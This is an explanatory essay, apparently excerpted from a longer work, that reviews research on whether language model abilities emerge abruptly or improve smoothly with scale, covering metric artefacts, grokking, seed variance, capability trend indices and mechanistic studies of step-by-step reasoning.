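AI developers train language models of the same design at several sizes and give them all the same tests. By 2022 they had noticed that some scores stayed at the level of guessing as the models got larger, then rose sharply.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of these cases. It called the abilities emergent because extrapolating from smaller models' scores would not have predicted them. Its main figure has eight graphs, each plotting scores on one test against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. One test consisted of short sums, such as adding three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training compute grew by several factors of ten, until the model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) suddenly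 did much better. Google's LaMDA models showed the same jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters scored no better than random guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

Another of the eight tests asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suspected its design was the cause. Google's later model PaLM, which had much the same design but 540 billion parameters, did better than chance.

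The model size at which writing out intermediate steps starts to help depends on the task and on how the model learned to write them. Prompting LaMDA to write a chain of thought improved its answers only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. When researchers instead trained LaMDA models to write down intermediate results in eight-digit addition, this helped from 40 million parameters, less than a thousandth of that size. The 100-billion threshold therefore may not mark the point where general reasoning begins.

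Wei and colleagues did not treat these sizes as fixed either. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice as large scored close to chance, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. These models are long obsolete, but researchers still disagree about how to interpret the graphs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

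### How the marking can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. The arithmetic used earlier for the 15-step task gives these figures for a ten-step answer, such as the ten digits of a long sum.

| Each step right, per cent | Wrong steps in ten, on average | Whole answer right, per cent |
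|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 11 |
| 90 | 1 | 35 |
| 95 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 90 |

A researcher who gives a mark only when the whole answer is right sees a model go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, while one who counts the wrong digits in the same answers sees the average fall from two to nearly none.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. A model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token. If the loss is the same at every step, the chance of getting all L steps right is e^(−L × loss). In the first three rows of the table the loss is about 0.22, 0.11 and 0.05, so it roughly halves each time. Two halvings before the first row, the loss would have been about 0.89, and the model would have got 41 per cent of the digits right but only about one whole answer in 7,500.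 It would almost certainly have scored zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

A gradual improvement can also look abrupt if the test is too short for rare successes to show up, or if the models are too far apart in size. Schaeffer and colleagues could use only four GPT-3 models, the largest with 175 billion parameters and the next with 6.7 billion, so any improvement between those two sizes would look like a leap.

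"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Marking whole answers right or wrong made both abilities seem to appear suddenly as the models grew. Counting the digits one would have to insert, delete or change to correct each answer showed the same outputs improving smoothly with size. Marking whole answers on many more questions showed that even the smallest model got some right.

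Schaeffer and colleagues also surveyed BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that Wei and colleagues had drawn on. It uses 39 scoring methods, but over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities involved just two of them, one requiring an exact match and the other giving a mark for choosing the right option. They then took small image networks, in which nobody had reported emergent abilities, and produced some by choosing harsh scoring methods. The paper won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

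Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide steady progress. On six tasks, they found that the loss was improving in small models even though the score was not. They also pointed out that many of the jumps were on multiple-choice tests, which don't require getting every step in a long chain right.

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute sudden jumps in multiple-choice scores to the scoring method, because the mark on each question changes from 0 to 1 when the right option overtakes the best wrong one. But if this happens at a different model size on each question, the average over a thousand questions will still rise gradually. The average jumps only if many marks change at about the same model size, and the scoring method alone doesn't explain why they would.

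A jump in the share of fully correct answers also matters to people who use the model, whatever caused it, because a single error can make an answer unusable, as one wrong digit can in a tax return. The metric argument shows only that such a jump is poor evidence of a threshold in the model's underlying mechanism.

### Where the change of metric fails

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think this work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), one of the more careful replies, Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by loss instead of by size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss had about the same scores whatever their size, so a small model with a lot of training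 could match a larger one with less.

On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and sets of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On these, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The first, the probability the model gave to the right option, also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The second was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better.

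The Brier score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. Suppose every question has four options and a model is always certain that the answer is A. It scores 0 on the quarter of questions where it is right and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75, though it knows no more than the first model and is only less confident. Du and colleagues found that scores did improve before the models passed the threshold, but to no better than 0.75. They suspect that the same thing happened in four of Schaeffer and colleagues' smooth curves, where they estimate that only the largest model did better than guessing.

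This is a good reply for multiple-choice exams but a weaker one for the mathematics problems. Du and colleagues marked those only as right or wrong, so the scores could still have been flat at first because a right answer requires many correct steps. The loss of 2.2 applies only to their models, because loss depends on the training text and how a developer divides it into tokens.

The threshold is also less abrupt than the word suggests, because scores begin to rise at a loss of 2.2 but do not jump there. A supporter of the threshold view might still find it striking that scores on exams and mathematics problems start to improve at the same loss. Supporters of the continuum view can reply that most of the tests had no such threshold, and that scores on the others rose gradually after it.

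### The same network trained twice

Two networks with the same design, size and data can turn out differently, because training starts from random values and goes through the examples in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small networks on addition, varying only the size and the seed, and tested them on longer sums than any in their training data.

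At many sizes, some networks handled the longer sums well and others badly, with few in between. As size increased, scores rose smoothly for some random seeds and jumped for others.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose every network scores either 5 or 95 per cent, and the share scoring 95 is one in ten for small networks, half for medium ones and nine in ten for large ones. The average score rises steadily with size, from 14 to 50 to 86 per cent. But a developer who trains only one network of each size will see a single jump from 5 to 95 per cent about four times in five. The jump is as likely to come between small and medium as between medium and large, so two developers using the same design could see it at different sizes.

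*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities appeared abruptly during training, probably because the network had learned the particular sparse attention patterns that the task needed. When this happened depended partly on luck. Attention is the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use at each point in the text, and a sparse pattern selects only a few of them, such as the token immediately before. The experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

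Strict scoring can exaggerate the gap between two groups of networks, but it can't explain why networks of the same size fall into two groups. These experiments are therefore better evidence for thresholds in the underlying mechanism than the 2022 graphs were. But they cover only small networks and one skill at a time.

### A small network learns to spell

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a sudden change while training one small network. A phase transition is an abrupt change of state, such as water boiling. The network had 3.6 million parameters and learned to write one character at a time from about a million characters of Shakespeare. They trained it with five different seeds and, at intervals over 600 steps, had it write 30,000 tokens. They counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

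The loss fell smoothly, but around steps 230 to 250 the average length of the correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different misspellings peaked and then fell sharply. At first the network wrote "y" over and over, then briefly "yo", and then "you".

Hong and Hong also divided the text into groups of 21 words and counted the correct words in each. If correct words occurred rarely and independently, the variance of these counts would roughly equal their mean, as in a Poisson distribution. The ratio of variance to mean was near 1 for correct words early on and well below 1 later, while the ratio for misspellings moved in the opposite direction. They regard this reversal as a main sign of a phase transition and stress that several independent measures changed together.

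The reversal has a simpler explanation. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − q for the number of correct words and q for the number of misspelled words. When q rises from 5 to 90 per cent, the first ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.10 and the second rises from 0.05 to 0.90. Any network that learns to spell will show this reversal, even if it learns gradually. The two ratios are mostly another measure of the share of correct words, so only the speed of the change could count as evidence of a transition.

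The change was fast but not instantaneous. At step 250 the network still misspelled many words, though it also wrote words such as "to" and "is", and common words such as "the" and "and" became stable only around step 350. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they used one design and one text, and that they did not look at what changed inside the network. Their experiment is at most evidence that what a model writes can change rapidly while its loss changes smoothly, and learning to spell words such as "you" is very different from learning to reason.

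### Many small jumps and a smooth total

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation for how the loss can fall so smoothly if networks learn individual skills in jumps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), they assume that a network's knowledge consists of a huge number of separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. One piece might be closing an open bracket, and another might be continuing a numbered list.

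Some pieces are needed far more often than others. Michaud and colleagues assume that the k-th most useful piece is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1 + α), where α is a positive number, and that networks learn the most useful pieces first. Once a network has learned n pieces, its remaining avoidable error comes from the pieces it hasn't learned. Their frequencies add up to a total roughly proportional to 1/n^α. This is a power law, like the smooth curve researchers see when they plot loss against size.

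If α = 1, a network that has learned 10 pieces lacks the one it needs in 5.8 per cent of cases. With 100 pieces the figure is 0.6 per cent, and with 1,000 it is 0.06 per cent. When the network learns the 11th piece, its success on the cases that need that piece rises from zero to 100 per cent, but its overall failure rate falls only from 5.8 to 5.3 per cent. Learning the 101st piece lowers the overall failure rate by 0.006 of a percentage point, which is too little to see on a graph.

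Michaud and colleagues trained networks on an artificial problem made of many small puzzles, some much more common than others. For each puzzle, the network had to learn which few positions in a string of ones and zeros mattered and output whether the number of ones in those positions was odd or even. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, while their average error followed a smooth power law. In the Pythia language models, the loss on some individual tokens dropped sharply at a certain model size, while the loss on others fell gradually. The researchers suggest that predicting a token depends on one piece of knowledge when the loss drops sharply and on several when it falls gradually.

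The evidence from real language is much weaker than that from the puzzles, since nobody can list the pieces that make up English. But the puzzles are enough to show that a model can improve smoothly overall while learning individual pieces suddenly.

The model can also represent a piece for general reasoning. Suppose the eleventh piece were a method for working out half of all the missing pieces whenever the network needed them. The failure rate would then fall from 5.8 to about 2.6 per cent, instead of to 5.3. This would produce a visible step in the loss if the network could use the method immediately when predicting the next token.

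### The trends in the best models

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, using the same kind of S-shaped curve as ADeLe but with a single ability for each model. The index was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi calls the latest frontier model, so 167 may no longer be the highest value.

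Epoch AI calculated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. The pace has been steady since then, at about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

METR's time horizons are easier to picture because they are measured in the time a skilled person needs for a task. GPT-4 succeeded half the time on tasks of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 on tasks of 214 minutes. METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute later found that a stricter version, which requires 80 per cent success, doubled every 4.2 months.

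A steady trend like this can look sudden to someone who follows a single task. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests a simple model in which an AI system is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then ½^(t/h), where h is its time horizon. With a horizon of one hour, it finishes an eight-hour task about once in 256 attempts. After three doublings of the horizon, which take a year at the slower of the recent rates, it succeeds half the time. Someone who tried the task only at the start and end of that year could easily conclude that the system had acquired a new ability, although its failure rate per minute had halved every four months.

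The most recent horizons are hard to measure because finding the length at which a model fails half the time requires many tasks that are too long for it, and METR has too few of these for the newest models. METR could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic let it test in early 2026, was at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. Without more long tasks, a sudden jump from 16 hours to 200 would look much the same as a steady rise to 30.

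### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* how well the company's base models predict text they were not trained on. A base model has been through prediction training but not yet through reinforcement learning. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average loss per token. The text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

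The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for over a year, and that groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model at about 0.76. He calls such abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted which would appear at which value. He expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

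Small differences like these compound over a long text, as they do over the steps of a calculation. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent, and that a typical passage of 100 tokens became about ten billion times more probable.

Pachocki's account of the mathematics is the best recent example of a threshold in performance at the largest scale, but the cause is hard to determine. Solving an open problem is one of the strictest possible measures, since a proof with one bad step in a hundred counts as a failure. Based on the table of ten steps, a model that was steadily becoming more reliable would be expected to produce no results for a year and then many. A new mechanism would produce the same pattern. To distinguish between the two explanations, OpenAI would need to publish how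 much of each proof the earlier models got right.

Perplexity is also a poor guide to some kinds of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and started to fall quickly only with GPT-5.3. Epoch's index rose by more than 24 points over much of that period. Most of the progress in those years therefore came from what OpenAI did after prediction training, above all teaching models to reason at length. Pachocki says that a chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

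There are doubts about the measurement too. thezvi mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the series, which may affect the comparison. He also mentions Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Models from different companies can at least be compared, since Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokens and got 0.819.

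### What a smooth index can rule out

Epoch's index rose at close to its usual pace between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. It should have jumped if general reasoning had suddenly appeared in one model and immediately improved its work in every field, so an abrupt improvement of that kind seems unlikely in that period. This counts against the most extreme version of the threshold view, in which a system suddenly goes from narrow to general and everyone can see the change.

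The index is much less informative about smaller or slower changes. If it were a plain average of 40 benchmarks, a jump from 10 to 90 per cent on one of them would raise it by only 2 points. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very sharply in 2026 while the index kept to its trend. Tracking only the best model at each date smooths the line further, because one company's leap looks only half as large if a competitor has already covered half the distance. The index would also rise smoothly if developers trained their models for one benchmark after another, as the specialisation view suggests.

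The faster pace since 2024 could reflect a new reasoning mechanism or more training on separate skills. It began around the time developers were learning to train models to reason at length. Ruthenis predicted that a new mechanism might form unnoticed and take over later, which would look roughly like faster progress without a sudden jump. But companies also began to spend far more on reinforcement learning, and doubling the effort on many separate skills would speed up progress too.

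The loss can miss the kind of ability in dispute. A general method that a model could apply only by writing out its working would hardly affect its prediction of the next token, so the visible step in the loss in Michaud's model might never appear, even if the method existed. Small networks allow a better test, because researchers can train them repeatedly with different seeds and inspect them at every stage. They can afford to train ten versions of a model with 410 million parameters. No company has published a second training run of a leading model, so nobody outside the companies knows whether GPT-6 Astra would have the same abilities if OpenAI had trained it from a different seed.

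## Whether networks learn one reasoning procedure or many

Some of the sharpest changes researchers have found in small networks involve arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic, which works like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 makes 2 because the count starts again after 12. Most of these experiments used a clock with 97 numbers. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols didn't show the order of the numbers.

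In the best-known run, the network was trained on half of the table for division. It could reproduce nearly all of that half after fewer than 1,000 training steps, but it showed very little ability to fill in the other half until about step 100,000. By about step 1,000,000 it filled in nearly all of it. Power and colleagues call this late change from memorised answers to a rule "grokking".

The length of the delay depended on the data. When the networks trained on about a quarter of a table of ways to rearrange five objects, removing one more percentage point of the table from training lengthened the delay by 40 to 50 per cent. When they trained on much more of a table, accuracy on the seen and unseen entries rose almost together. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the networks memorised the entries they had seen but did not learn to fill in the unseen ones, even with 95 per cent of the table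 in training.

### The slow change beneath the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a network added numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, as on a clock. The network had learned to do this from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums.

The network places each number on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. It then scores every possible answer c with cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The right answer scores 1 and all the others score less, but sometimes only slightly. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the answer off by 8 gets about 1.4.

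Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five waves seriously harmed the network's performance, while deleting everything else reduced the error by 70 per cent.

They could now follow the method through training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers. Over the next 8,000 passes, its error on unseen sums barely moved, but deleting the five waves increasingly damaged its answers on the training sums, so it was coming to depend on the waves. The memorised answers faded and accuracy on unseen sums jumped only later, between passes 9,400 and 14,000. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the network's adjustable numbers. The circle method needs smaller numbers than memorising thousands of answers does.

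So performance had a sharp threshold, but the mechanism behind it had formed gradually. This resembles the sequence Ruthenis predicted for general intelligence, in which a mechanism forms unnoticed and takes over later, although this mechanism can only do addition modulo 113.

Grokking alone is not a sign of reasoning. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in tasks with images and molecules and eliminated it in arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They suggest it may occur in any model whose search for a solution balances error against complexity.

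A network trained on multiplication can learn much the same method as one trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that such a network turns multiplication into addition by working with exponents. On a clock of seven numbers, for example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴. Adding the exponents gives 3⁷, which equals 3 on this clock, as does 6 × 4 = 24. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that a multiplication table on a clock of 97 numbers, without zero, is identical to an addition table on a clock of 96, apart from the names of the symbols. A network that sees only arbitrary symbols therefore has the same puzzle to solve in both cases, so the shared method need not mean that one procedure serves two subjects.

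### When practice on many tasks extends to new ones

A stronger case for a threshold comes from networks that learn to do tasks they were not trained on. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), a task is a hidden rule that multiplies each of eight numbers by a fixed weight and adds the results. The network is given up to 16 slightly noisy examples of a rule and predicts each output from the examples before it. The researchers drew the training data from a fixed collection of rules and varied the collection's size.

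Suppose a rule has only one weight and the training rules were "times 2" and "times 5". The network could learn to pick the known rule that best fits the examples, or it could learn to calculate the weight from them. Both methods work if the hidden rule is "times 2". If it is "times 3", a network that picks a known rule will answer as if it were "times 2", while one that calculates the weight will answer correctly.

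When trained on up to about 64 rules, the networks behaved as if they were choosing among known rules. As the number of rules grew, their performance shifted smoothly towards that of the calculating method. But the effect of further training on the same rules reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below that range, it made a network rely more on those rules, while above it, the network got better at rules it had never seen, even though choosing among the known ones would have given a lower training error.

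The study by Raventós and colleagues is probably the best controlled evidence that a network can switch from recognising tasks to solving them. They infer that performance would change abruptly only with unlimited examples of each rule, but they regard the switch between methods as a true phase transition.

The experiment also showed the switch in only one family of tasks. Every rule, old or new, was a weighted sum, and no test checked whether the network improved at anything else. The threshold was lower for a smaller network, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, so in this range a network with more capacity needed more variety before it stopped relying on the rules it knew. Doubling the number of inputs roughly doubled the threshold.

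If commercial models behave similarly, practice on enough invented games could teach a model to win almost any short game of that type without changing how it handles contracts. Raventós and colleagues caution that nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them, so their figures can't predict when a language model would cross such a threshold.

### Comparing facts and chaining them

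*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) shows that two similar abilities can differ in generality. Small transformers learned invented facts and then had to combine them without writing out any steps. In the comparison task, a network might learn two people's ages and have to identify the older person. In the composition task, it might learn that Ann's boss is Ben and that Ben lives in Oslo, and have to identify where Ann's boss lives.

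The networks learned both comparison and composition, but only after training far beyond the point where they had memorised the examples. When tested on facts they had learned individually but never combined with others in training, they could still make comparisons but failed at composition.

The paper traces this to the order of the layers. A network can look up two ages at the same time in its early layers and compare them in later ones. To find where Ann's boss lives, it must first identify him as Ben and then look up his city in a later layer. But the later layers store only facts that were used as a second step during training. Writing "Ben" down should remove this obstacle, because the name would then go back in at the first layer.

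*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that reuse the same layers, which should make a fact available at every stage. It found that networks that had grokked and networks that had not used the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of data. It concluded that grokking connects memorised facts to an existing structure, and that grokking and the formation of a general circuit can each happen without the other.

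Larger models learn from far more varied text and see most of it only about once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) followed a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. Different groups of data went from memorisation to generalisation at different times. The paper tracks this change through the routes that examples take between parts of the network, and these routes become more alike, so the evidence is partly indirect. A single general mechanism should have improved many groups at once, unless it needed knowledge that the model acquired at a different time in each field.

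### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

When a language model does a short sum without writing any steps, it may combine many simple rules instead of using a single method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined several models and found a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 34 + 52, one neuron might make answers from 80 to 89 more likely, and another might do the same for answers that end in 6. Neither neuron can do the sum alone, but 86 is the only answer that both make more likely. Combinations of such rules accounted for most of the models' accuracy. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), Valle and Reid count this as evidence that models can appear to follow an algorithm when they are combining many narrow rules.

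*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the size of the answer on one path and worked out its last digit on another. The part that worked out the last digit was also active in other settings, such as predicting the year of a journal volume, so a narrow rule can be useful for more than one kind of task.

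A rule-based method and a set of rules of thumb can be similar. Nanda's network also adds up signals, in this case five waves, none of which can reliably pick out the right answer alone. The main difference is that the waves work for every pair of numbers on the clock, while a set of narrow rules can miss some.

Those gaps can stay hidden on ordinary questions. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on questions that require two linked facts. Models often go straight from the first name to the answer, without working out the link, because the two frequently occur together. When researchers removed such shortcuts, accuracy fell by a factor of nearly three. The review also cites evidence that extra training can make a model switch from guessing to looking up the facts in order, which would be another local threshold.

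### Two tasks with the same brackets

Valle and Reid tested whether writing out steps makes a network's method more general. Their transformers had only about a million parameters, too few for ordinary language, so the tasks used nested brackets such as ([]{}). One task was to list the brackets that lead to the most deeply nested pair. The other was to find the largest group of neighbouring empty pairs. In some versions, the training examples included a reasoning trace that removed irrelevant brackets step by step until only the answer remained.

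Networks trained without traces on a single depth of nesting got 99.8 per cent of new strings right at that depth and none at other depths. Training on many depths helped a great deal. The table gives the average success on depths the researchers held out of training.

| Depths held out (deepest-pair task) | Without traces, per cent | With traces, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 80.5 | 98.0 |
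| Greatest | 50.9 | 66.7 |
| Smallest | 39.6 | 21.6 |

Traces therefore helped networks much more at depths between those seen in training than at depths beyond them. They hurt performance on the shallowest strings, whose traces were much longer than any in training. When the researchers replaced the contents of the traces with dots, success on the middle depths fell to 4.3 per cent, so the gain came from the steps and not from the extra computation.

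Valle and Reid also trained single networks on both tasks. They hoped that training on a depth in one task would help a network handle that depth in the other task, where it was missing, but it did not. With traces, the success rate on the middle depths was 92.7 per cent, compared with 98.0 per cent for networks trained on only one task. The researchers conclude that the networks had learned separate solutions for the two tasks.

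This result is evidence against the idea that training on step-by-step reasoning automatically produces a shared procedure, but the test was hard. The traces for one task remove the shallowest pairs first, while those for the other remove the outermost brackets, so the tasks had little procedure to share. The networks were also near the limit of their capacity, and a larger one might have shared more between the tasks.

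### A spectrum set by how far back a step must look

In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) propose that the two are ends of a spectrum, and that a model's place on it depends on how much of the preceding text is needed to determine the next token in its training data. In their theory, a model learns to reason in steps if a short stretch is enough, but relies on overall resemblance to examples it has seen if the next token depends on a long stretch.

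Suppose a model only ever needs the last three tokens to choose the next one. Its possible steps then form a de Bruijn graph, which has a point for every run of three tokens and a line, called an edge, from each run to every run that can follow it. If the model has just written ABC and adds D, it moves from the point ABC to the point BCD. A chain of thought is a path through the graph from a starting point to an answer, and a model that has learned all the edges can follow paths it has never seen.

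Learning the edges takes far fewer examples than learning the paths. If a graph has 20 stages with three points each, and each point leads to all three points at the next stage, it has 171 edges but about 3.5 billion paths. Nine well-chosen paths would include every edge.

Random examples also work well. Nadgir and colleagues prove that the average number needed to cover all but a share ε of the paths is at most |E|/ε, where |E| is the number of edges. For 95 per cent of the paths in the imagined graph, that is at most 3,420 examples, or about one path in a million. The proof works because missing a rare edge leaves few paths uncovered. If an edge lies on a share q of the paths, t random examples all miss it with probability (1 − q)^t, and missing it leaves at most a share q of the paths uncovered. Adding up q(1 − q)^t for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives 1 whatever q is, so for a given ε the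 bound depends only on the number of edges.

They also prove that, in certain graphs of this kind, short paths include every edge, so a model could learn from short examples and solve much longer problems. In experiments with transformers of about 800,000 parameters, the number of examples needed grew in proportion to the number of edges. Some networks learned over 95 per cent of the paths after seeing as few as one in 100 billion of them. But the standard was lenient, since a path counted as learned if the network gave it more than a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely.

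A path is complete only when the network has learned every edge in it, just as a long calculation is correct only when every step is, so gradual learning can again look like a threshold. General reasoning seems to appear with the last few edges, although the network learned them the same way as the others.

### Writing down where the problem stands

To test the theory on a language model, Nadgir and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Some versions only named each operation (subtract 10, divide by −4, subtract 13, divide by 2). Others also wrote the equation each operation produced: −4(2x + 13) = −132, then 2x + 13 = 33, then 2x = 20, then x = 10. A reader can finish the problem from 2x + 13 = 33 alone, but not from "subtract 13 from both sides" alone.

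The version that wrote every equation got 97.3 per cent of the answers right. The version that only named the operations got 58.7 per cent, hardly better than the version that wrote no working, which got 56.4 per cent. Extra length doesn't explain the difference. In a similar test with stories about who believes what, the model got 86.6 per cent of questions right when it kept a running record of the relevant beliefs, but only 43.8 per cent when it commented on each event at nearly the same length.

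With every equation written out, accuracy stayed fairly steady up to problems of 12 operations, the longest in training, and then fell. Under the most optimistic reading of the theory, accuracy should have held on longer problems too. But longer problems start with longer equations, and the training examples probably did not cover all the edges that these equations require.

Writing every equation also made the model easier to mislead. The researchers sometimes replaced its next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides, which a careful solver can undo. When they did this with a probability of 20 per cent at each step, the version that wrote every equation gave 333 correct answers, compared with 473 for the version that only named operations. The first version tended to carry a mistake from one equation into the next. If the researchers inserted an equation from another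 problem, it tended to solve that equation instead.

Nadgir and colleagues recommend a moderate number of written equations as a compromise between accuracy and robustness. But the more robust version's robustness isn't much of an achievement, because errors in the working did less harm when the answer depended less on it. Even without interference, 16.6 per cent of that version's correct answers came after incorrect working.

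### Limited memory and hidden structure

The researchers then tested whether two larger models from 2025, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, could reason from short contexts. Each model could see only the question and the tokens it had written most recently. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 14B model kept three quarters of its usual accuracy when it could see its last 70 tokens, although its correct solutions averaged more than 992. To keep the same share of its accuracy, it needed 400 tokens on the harder problems of MATH-500, where its correct solutions averaged more than 4,027, and 900 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where they averaged more than 6,054. The 32B model needed the same number of tokens or fewer.

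A random selection of earlier tokens was almost useless, but this is a weak control because scattered tokens don't form readable text. A continuous passage from earlier in the solution would have been better. The main result still suggests that much of these models' reasoning on such problems is local, though the lost accuracy shows that some of it is not. The question, which the models could always see, may also do much to keep them on track.

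The most important experiment for the threshold view again used small networks. Nadgir and colleagues took paths from their artificial graphs, divided them into blocks of tokens and renamed the tokens differently in each block. The result was like a book in which every page uses a different substitution cipher. The text keeps its structure, so a reader who discovers the ciphers needs to learn the language only once.

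The networks did not achieve this saving. An edge that appeared in several blocks now looked like several different edges, and the number of training examples they needed grew with the number of apparent edges. They learned the observed transitions but not the simpler pattern underlying them.

This is evidence against small networks having a general ability to find hidden structure, but they do sometimes find it. The arithmetic networks discovered a circle behind arbitrary symbols after many passes over a small table. No one has shown whether a large model would decode the ciphers, but it might if it wrote out its attempts.

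### How general the mechanisms are

Induction heads are the best candidate for a general mechanism that appears suddenly, but they do something very simple. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, describes them as parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. This helps the model complete an invented name that has already appeared once in the text. Small models acquired induction heads during a short period of training in which they also became much better at using earlier text of many kinds. But even two-layer transformers have them, so this threshold is far too low to separate general reasoners from other systems.

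Pan and colleagues describe a related part that is active during a chain of thought. It retrieves the latest result so that the model can continue from it, for example by looking back at "Step 4" to write "Step 5". This part could also work in any subject, but it doesn't supply the knowledge of what the next step should be. In Nadgir and colleagues' theory, that knowledge is in the edges, and a model has to learn each subject's edges from examples.

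The thresholds in mechanism that researchers have found are therefore mostly limited to narrow sets of problems, such as a table of sums, a family of regression problems or one kind of deduction. At least one of these mechanisms formed gradually, even though accuracy changed suddenly. This fits the continuum view, especially Hanson's picture of a mind with many parts. For networks, it also fits the specialisation view, because researchers have so far found no mechanism that solves unfamiliar problems in every field.

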